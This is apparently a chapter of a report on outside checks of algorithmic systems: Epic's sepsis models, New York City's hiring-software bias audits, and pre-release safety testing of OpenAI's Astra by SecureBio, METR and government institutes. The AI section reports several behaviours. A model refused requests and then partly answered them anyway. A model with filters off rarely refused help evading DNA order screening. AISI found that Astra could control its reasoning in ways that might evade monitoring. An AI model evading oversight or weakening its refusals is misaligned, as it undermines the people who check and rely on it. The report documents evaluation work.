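The best evidence that the new version is better comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two versions on the same patients. The study covered 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the new version on its own data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's.

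The new version's results still varied a lot between health systems.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

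A smaller share of alerts was correct at Michigan than at MetroHealth, even though MetroHealth had the least sepsis, because the model raised false alarms for 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis, against 4% of MetroHealth's. A hospital therefore can't predict its own results by combining its sepsis rate with another hospital's sensitivity and specificity. It also can't rely on another hospital's alert threshold. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

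Differences in patients probably explain much of the variation. The new version did better at hospitals where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worse at referral hospitals with complicated cases. The original model had done worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

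The sepsis rates in the table exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the new version gives no reliable score until then. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. A threshold that catches 60% of the rest therefore catches only about 42% of the total.

The AUCs are also high partly because they include emergency visits. Dutta and colleagues report that Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based health system, tested the new version on 198,494 visits and got an AUC of 0.89. But 68% of those visits were by people the emergency department sent home, few of whom had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, which is a fairer comparison with Michigan's original 0.63.

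Mass General Brigham tested the software silently for five and a half months, calculating scores without showing them to clinicians, so the scores could not influence what doctors ordered. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics, so a live alert can prompt those orders and make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The alerts in the four-system study were live, which may have inflated the results, although sepsis rates there stayed about the same after the new version was introduced.

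The silent test's results also depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure and 0.85 under the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to track sepsis. At a threshold of 9, 11.4% of alerts were right under Sepsis-3, but only 6.8% and 5.9% under the other two. No more than half of the alerts were right at any threshold.

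A 2026 review of outside studies put the sepsis model's average AUC at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies had used its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, and that the review's call for hospitals to validate locally matched its own guidance to customers.

The same argument resumed in October 2026 over a separate Epic model for children. Researchers tested it on 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York facilities, according to TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases*. It caught 36% of the 189 sepsis cases, and a smaller share among Black children. Only 3% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply that it raised false alarms for 1% to 2% of the children without sepsis, but only about one visit in 900 involved sepsis, so the false alarms still far outnumbered the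 correct alerts. The model was right about 99% of the children it didn't flag, but a program that never raised an alert would have been too.

Epic replied that the researchers had used different criteria for sepsis and that each hospital configures the model for its own patients. It also pointed to a hospital system in Atlanta where children with sepsis got fluids faster after the model was introduced.

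### What US rules require

The federal rules on such software don't require a hospital to repeat Michigan's test. They have required vendors of certified record software to supply a "model card", a standard set of facts about each predictive tool, and to manage the tool's risks. In October 2026 the federal health IT office, ONC, removed both requirements, effective December 28, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

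Vendors will also no longer have to submit plans for testing their certified products in real use, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. They may still have duties under customer contracts, non-discrimination law and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. A hospital can demand accuracy figures in its contract, but it will have to take the initiative.

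The FDA can require evidence from a vendor if the software counts as a medical device. Under its January 2026 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency may choose not to regulate software that predicts future heart trouble, but software that predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours remains a device. A sepsis alert looks more like the second kind, and CITI Program, a training provider, lists such alerts among the functions that remain devices. But the FDA has removed most of its earlier language about time-critical decisions, as National Law Review notes, and the guidance is not binding.

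In May 2026 the FDA cleared a rival sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University. Suchi Saria, who led its development, said that no other cleared product monitors for sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). If she is right, Epic's model has no such clearance. Clearance wouldn't replace a hospital's own test, because the evidence behind it comes from other hospitals' patients.

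Hospitals can also keep using a model after others have found that it performs poorly. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

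## New York City's hiring law: audits that employers must buy

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city council passed in late 2021, bars employers in the city from using certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The requirement has applied since July 5, 2023. New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024).

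### Who must buy an audit

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion, if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

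Hardly any employer leaves hiring entirely to software, so whether the law covers an employer usually depends on how much weight its recruiters give the software's score. If two employers use identical software, the law may require an audit only from the one that relies on it more. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and job applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

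Software vendors had lobbied for narrow definitions. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules in *Auditing Work*. Many civil society groups wanted the city to delete "substantially assist", because employers could use the phrase to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the phrase, as industry wanted.

Only employers and employment agencies have duties under the law. The city has little power over software companies based elsewhere, so it put the duty on their customers. As a result, these customers must buy the audit but usually have neither the software's code nor its training data.

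The auditor must be an outside expert with no financial stake in the tool or the employer. But the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and economists who studied pollution auditors in India found that this arrangement led to false readings.

The employer must post on its website a summary of the latest audit and the date it began using the tool. It must also tell applicants that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different process, but the employer needn't provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

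Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, job posting or applicant counts as a separate violation, so employers can't work out what ignoring it would cost. Wright and colleagues put the maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming a single violation that lasts all year.

### The impact ratio

An auditor must report how the tool treated people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women for interviews. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35, so the women's impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70.

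US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example would have needed to select at least 80 women to meet that threshold. An employer can sometimes justify a lower ratio, and a higher one doesn't protect the employer from every discrimination claim.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. Under the law, an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.3 may keep using the tool without fixing anything, as long as it publishes the number. Other discrimination laws still apply.

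Many tools score applicants instead of giving a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticise this measure in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The audit would report an impact ratio of 1, which means equal rates. If the employer then interviews only the top 40 applicants, and 30 of them are men, it selects 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The impact ratio at that cut-off is 0.33, which the audit would not show.

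The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who do the job well. A tool that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 for every large group, even though it would be useless. A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair, because the applicants in one group may have been better qualified. An auditor would need evidence about job performance to tell, and the law doesn't require any.

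The required audit also omits age and disability. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out that federal law prohibits employers from discriminating on either ground through automated tools, and gives graduation year as an example of information that can act as a proxy for age. A tool that marked down everyone who graduated before 2000 could reject most older applicants and still get excellent ratios for sex and race.

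Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes sense for very small groups, because one extra selection in a group of five people moves the selection rate by 20 percentage points. But because the threshold is a percentage, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,999 in a pool of 100,000 applicants, which is more than enough people for a reliable rate. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, employers omitted 20% of the ratios on this ground, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

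### Looking for the audits

The city keeps no public register of audits, so Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for them as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers what the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report.

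The study can't establish that violations are widespread, because an outsider can't tell which of the employers with no report on their websites are breaking the law. Such an employer may not use these tools at all, or may have decided that it doesn't rely on one enough for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the report where nobody would find it. It may also have an audit and have chosen to keep it private. Wright and colleagues call these cases "null compliance". Because of them, they could count the employers that had visibly complied but could not calculate what share of covered employers had done so.

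Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York City jobs. The researchers drew most of the sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant workers.

The results that employers published were mostly favorable. Across 13 distinct reports, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down its report before their study began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories.

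The most likely explanation is that employers publish good results and hide bad ones. Wright and colleagues can't prove this, but employers have an incentive to do it. Publishing a bad ratio breaks no city rule, but it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the employer for discrimination. A lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines, so a company's lawyers might well advise it to risk the fines rather than publish.

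### What the published audits contain

By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports from 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 9 in 386 found earlier, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8.

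Missing data is a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires auditors to report how many people they left out for this reason, but not to estimate how much leaving them out affects the results.

Gerchick and colleagues made that estimate by calculating the highest and lowest ratios that the applicants with missing data could produce. Suppose the example of 200 men and 200 women also included 50 applicants who hadn't stated their sex. The table shows the women's impact ratio under different assumptions about those 50, with the men's selection rate held at 50%.

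| The 50 applicants of unknown sex | Women selected | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 70 of 200 | 35% | 0.70 |
| All women, none selected | 70 of 250 | 28% | 0.56 |
| All women, all selected | 120 of 250 | 48% | 0.96 |

A tool with a published ratio of 0.70 could therefore have a true ratio well below the four-fifths line or comfortably above it. Among the real audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst assumption. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this assumption is unrealistic. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share fell to 28%.

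An audit may also contain little or no data from the employer that posts it, because the law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same analyses, according to Gerchick and colleagues. This isn't necessarily a breach, but an applicant to JetBlue learns little from such an audit about how JetBlue uses the tool.

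When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to give every large group a ratio near 1, whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Auditors differed even in how they calculated the ratios. The most selected group should have a ratio of 1 and every other group a lower one, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison. Some organisations posted the next year's audit at the same web address as the previous one, which erased the earlier results.

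Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that auditor in which a tool had failed.

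### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly. One compared it to the first pancake, which is usually awful but has to be made before the better ones.

The auditors' main practical difficulty was getting data. As Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Vendors often hold the data, but the law does not require them to share it. Some vendors cited trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get what the audit needed.

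The same auditor said the city's guidance barely covered how to choose a sample, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results". Auditors also said people in the trade still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split between men and women, because the US population is split about evenly.

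The auditors disagreed about what independence requires. Some sold advice on fixing problems along with the audit and saw no conflict. Others thought an auditor should only assess, and two firms that gave advice refused to call themselves auditors for that reason. Two interviewees pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Local Law 144 has no comparable ban, and some firms found that consulting paid better than the yearly audit. Employers did a few early audits in-house and argued that another department of the same company counted as independent.

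One auditor said the process helped clients by giving them a single document describing their AI system and getting them to think about how to use it responsibly. Some clients who had been reluctant to share data became more willing after the first results showed a problem.

The European Union's Digital Services Act also lets the examined company choose its auditor, but gives the auditor more power. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes the Act's requirement that very large online platforms and search engines undergo an independent audit every year. Article 37 makes the platform pay for the audit, give the auditor access to its data and premises, and answer questions. The auditor may not sell related consulting services to the platform in the year before or after the audit. The audit covers the platform's duties under the Act, such as assessing the risks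 its service creates, and ends in a positive or negative opinion. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the platform must say within a month how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and must justify any it rejects. The platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but the regulator gets the full version.

### The state checks the city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. It had received none by September 2024, a spokesperson told Columbia News Service (*City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024). Rejected applicants rarely know whether software affected the decision, let alone whether the employer gave its score enough weight for the law to apply, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

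In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, to see how complaints were handled. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and audited the HireVue tools mentioned above.

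The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies' published audits that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies had posted the results. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, although it admitted that it had little technical expertise.

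The 17 are possible violations, and nobody has established how many were real. More seriously, the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. So neither the department's count nor the Comptroller's covers employers that published nothing, where the worst violations would be.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more use of the technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations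 the Comptroller had found. If it kept relying on complaints, the department would still have no good way to find an employer that ignores the law.

### Changes in 2026

The department had yet to fulfill most of its promises in August 2026, when Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations. Through Local Law 25 of 2026, the city council has also ordered a study and public report on how these tools affect employees.

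Enforcement may become tougher under new leadership. Sam Levine, who previously worked at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects him to enforce the city's rules more aggressively, with more money and staff. That forecast is about the whole department, which polices much more than hiring software.

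Newer state hiring laws have mostly adopted New York City's notice requirement but not its audit requirement. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI, although the state has postponed the detailed rules. Connecticut will require written notices from October 2027. It won't require bias audits, but courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. Connecticut employers will therefore have a reason to buy an audit, but they won't have to publish unfavorable results.

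## SecureBio and OpenAI's Astra: testing a model just before release

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it let several outside groups test the model. One of them, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent biological catastrophes, tested how much Astra could help someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI invited SecureBio voluntarily, unlike employers in New York, who have to buy an audit. No law required outside tests of such models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

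OpenAI had said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's hacking abilities before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Early results had suggested that the model might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks with little human guidance. OpenAI had worried about biology for longer, and had been taking precautions since 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in the subject.

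### From contract to system card

A pre-release test starts with a contract in which the developer and the evaluator agree when the evaluator will have access, which versions of the model it will get and what it must keep secret. SecureBio also forbids developers from training their models on its test questions.

The developer then supplies the model, usually in several versions, because a model on sale has two layers of protection against misuse. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, scan each conversation and block it if it looks hazardous. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra, with OpenAI's filters switched off, and also received a "railfree", or helpful-only, version with neither layer. For Astra, OpenAI again supplied a railfree version, as well as one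 with its filters off and two with safeguards on.

A version that can still refuse is harder to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two scores for each of four laboratory knowledge tests that OpenAI ran itself, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as right. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions. The middle column shows estimates of the scores SecureBio's method would have given, assuming that refusals scored zero.

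| OpenAI's test of Astra | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals count as right | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | about 60% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published lab protocols | 41.4% | about 43% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | about 86% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | about 57% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On the tacit-knowledge test, which covers things people normally learn only by doing the work, Astra either scores well below the experts or beats them, depending on how the tester treats refusals. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, under which Astra passed three of the four thresholds. It therefore treated Astra as a model that could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological threat.

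Some of SecureBio's own tests are sets of difficult questions about biology and laboratory work. Others give the model software tools and a long job, such as rebuilding a biological AI program from the scientific paper that describes it. Another test mixes harmless and hazardous prompts to check whether the model refuses only the hazardous ones. SecureBio's scientists also question the model themselves.

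The conversations can reveal things that the scores don't show. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its scientists spent about 22 hours talking to the model. SecureBio reported that they found the model sometimes refused a request and then supplied part of the answer anyway, as the automated tests had also suggested. Anyone who only counted refusals would have recorded those replies as safe.

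If the evaluator finds a problem early enough, the developer can fix it before release, as happened with Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026 and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One test consists of requests for help getting genetic sequences past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the filters off, GPT-6.2 refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

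The filters still blocked every such request. But attackers can sometimes get around filters, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers, so SecureBio wanted the model to refuse too. OpenAI supplied new versions on November 6, and the updated model refused every request with the filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. Passing the test that exposed the fault doesn't prove that OpenAI fixed it everywhere, because the model may have learned to refuse that kind of request and little else. Still, the outside test very probably gave the public a layer of protection that was missing two weeks earlier.

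Before SecureBio publishes a report, the developer reads it and points out any confidential business information. The developer also writes its own summary of SecureBio's test for the system card, the document it publishes with the model, and many readers will see only that summary.

### Four working days

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra. NPR, citing SecureBio's disclosure, reported that SecureBio got four business days, spread over six calendar days, and reduced the scope of its assessment. According to AEF-1, the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

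Short tests are common. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for about a week. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 took longer, 15 weekdays from first access to final report, and it needed the first five to produce preliminary findings. At that pace, its access to Astra would have ended before it reported anything to OpenAI.

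Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test a version that customers never use, while one who waits for the final version has little time left. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI therefore gave SecureBio an early version and then sent launch candidates for a second round. Testing twice takes more work from both sides, but it let SecureBio find the weak refusals and check the fix.

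### What SecureBio found

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about problems that arise in virology laboratories. A model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Astra scored 57.8%, the highest result SecureBio had seen at that point. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

Astra's other results were less consistent, as the system card's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

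| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work on especially dangerous pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| Knowledge that only a few specialists have | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilding published biological AI programs | 69% | 83% |
| Getting past DNA order checks | 72.6% | 72.8% |

Astra was clearly better than its predecessor at one long task and no better, or somewhat worse, at answering questions outside virology. In June, SecureBio had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the published programs' performance, but that figure evidently came from a different set of tasks, since the table shows Sol at 69% on the six tasks that both models attempted. Comparing the June figure with Astra's 83% would therefore hide almost all of the improvement.

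The two railfree models scored almost identically on the DNA order checks. However, one of Astra's answers was the first that SecureBio had ever given full marks. SecureBio's experts then examined that answer and doubted that the approach would be efficient or reliable, so they left open whether it would work in practice.

These results support the claim that Astra can answer practical virology questions better than most virologists. They don't show that a novice with Astra could make a pathogen. To test that, researchers would have to watch people try comparable but harmless work in a laboratory, with and without the model's help. OpenAI acknowledges that such studies could change its conclusion about Astra. SecureBio's question scores also leave out refusals, so they measure the model's knowledge, not how much help an ordinary customer would get.

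SecureBio disclosed a similar limit in its earlier GPT-5.5 report. It found that the model usually steered dangerous questions towards safer answers. But SecureBio hadn't systematically tried to break the safeguards, so it was uncertain whether they would hold against a highly motivated user. It concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something sophisticated was still a critical concern.

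OpenAI's four-paragraph summary of the Astra test includes the scores and the experts' doubts about the DNA answer. It omits how many days SecureBio had and the fact that SecureBio had reduced the test's scope, both of which readers could learn only from SecureBio.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose members include SecureBio. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about the conditions they worked under and their conflicts of interest.

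SecureBio helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies the rules. It asks developers for model versions as close as possible to what customers will get, and for versions without safeguards. If it thinks its access was too limited to assess something, it says so in its public report and gives the dates of access and the likely effect of the limits on its judgement.

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and tests others' models for free. It discloses which arrangement applied and never accepts funding that depends on the results. This is stricter than New York's hiring law, which also lets the examined company pay but doesn't require anyone to publish the terms. Even with disclosure, though, an evaluator has an incentive to please a paying company, which can decide whom to invite next time.

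The developer may advise on methods. OpenAI, for example, suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2. This helps because the developer knows the model best, and a poorly run test would underestimate the model's capabilities. SecureBio decides which methods to use, interprets the evidence and writes the report.

SecureBio lets developers have trade secrets removed from its reports, but not unfavourable findings. It also withholds information that could help someone cause harm. Readers can't check the removed passages, so SecureBio states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

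SecureBio has added its own protections for its tests. The main one is a set of tasks that nobody outside the organisation ever sees. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the hidden ones, it has probably encountered the shared tasks in training. This comparison matters because OpenAI runs SecureBio's virology questions itself. SecureBio also plants distinctive strings of text in its tests to make leaked copies easier to find. It gives developers only overall scores, so they can't work out which questions their model got wrong and train it on those.

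If SecureBio considers the results safe to release, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, to prevent others from taking its findings out of context. If it later finds an error or changes its mind, it publishes a correction.

AEF-1 gave SecureBio a figure of 20 days to compare its four days against and a reason to publish the comparison, but no power to insist on the longer period. The disclosure put some pressure on OpenAI. The GPT-6.2 test two months later was longer, although there is no evidence that the disclosure was the cause.

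### METR's early tests were not audits

Evaluators have sometimes had to correct exaggerated accounts of their work. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people came to believe it had audited the models. METR responded that nobody should consider the tests audits. It called them informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight.

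METR's reasons were that it had signed confidentiality agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, that the companies had made no formal commitment to consider its findings when deciding on release, and that its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, METR couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the final version. OpenAI had improved that version in some areas where earlier versions had struggled, so METR's results may have understated the abilities of the model the public got.

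Later tests were more formal but still depended on the developer's terms. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its report before publication. In 2026 METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of that model's limited release, and a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. METR calls both independent "predeployment" evaluations and still doesn't use the word "audit". Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer to audits, since they cover the company's whole argument about danger and not just one model.

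METR also argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage the risks of AI, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. OpenAI's staff, for example, were using Astra as a coding agent before its release, and OpenAI considered the model's hacking abilities serious enough to require safeguards for that internal use. A test timed to the public launch comes too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use.

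### Bargaining power

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, lists three purposes for outside testing. Outsiders can confirm a company's results, for example by rerunning its tests or checking whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. They can test the model with their own methods to check the company's conclusions. Or they can add expertise that the company's staff lack.

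SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra using its own methods, and OpenAI also used SecureBio's virology questions in its internal testing. SecureBio's role didn't include confirming OpenAI's reasoning about whether Astra was safe enough to release, so its involvement doesn't imply that it approved the release decision.

The Forum wants evaluators to receive only the minimum information they need, and wants developers to decide how to engage them "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results. The companies have good reason to worry about security. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models, and they later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. A leak of a railfree model would be far worse, because the model would help anyone who asked.

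But security doesn't explain why an evaluator should get four days with a model instead of 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If an evaluator turns down a bad offer, it learns nothing, and the company can release the model anyway. Kokotajlo wants a law that requires outside evaluations and sets how extensive they must be.

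Evaluators' dependence on AI companies can also affect them in less obvious ways. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. In August 2026, it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Funding on that scale makes an evaluator less dependent on the companies for money, but the evaluator still depends on them for access to unreleased models.

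On September 29, 2026, President Trump presented a document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised, among other things, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, so an evaluator can't use it to demand more time. According to NPR, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

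### State institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies, but they also need developers' consent to test unreleased models. Their main advantage over a nonprofit is that they can draw on government experts and secret information. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders may be especially helpful in classified areas, where a company may lack the necessary knowledge.

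AISI is a research body inside Britain's technology ministry. CAISI belongs to NIST, the measurement agency that tested face recognition, and works on standards as well as tests. CAISI has also examined models without their makers' invitation. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It could do this because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, whereas nobody can test an unreleased OpenAI model without OpenAI's help.

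AISI tested Astra's monitorability, or how well people can oversee a model by reading its written reasoning. It estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve competition mathematics problems of about 31 minutes' difficulty half the time, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also better at controlling its written reasoning, following instructions to keep it within a constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for its predecessor.

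AISI, a state institute, concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI hadn't tested whether Astra could actually do so, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It also had limited testing time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. In this case, OpenAI published the limitations in the system card.

Governments have also begun to write guidance for other evaluators. The international network of state institutes completed its first best-practice document around the time of its meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI (2026). This technical manual for people who run existing, automatically graded tests advises them to define exactly what they want to measure before choosing a test, to compare the automatic grader with human judgement on a sample of answers, and to record every change they make.

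This advice is sound, but it covers only a small part of what SecureBio did. The manual from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, assessments by human experts and studies of how much a model helps people. It also excludes designing new tests and interpreting the results. It has no chapter on how long an evaluator needs or who controls publication, the questions that caused trouble in the Astra case.

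### Models that recognise a test

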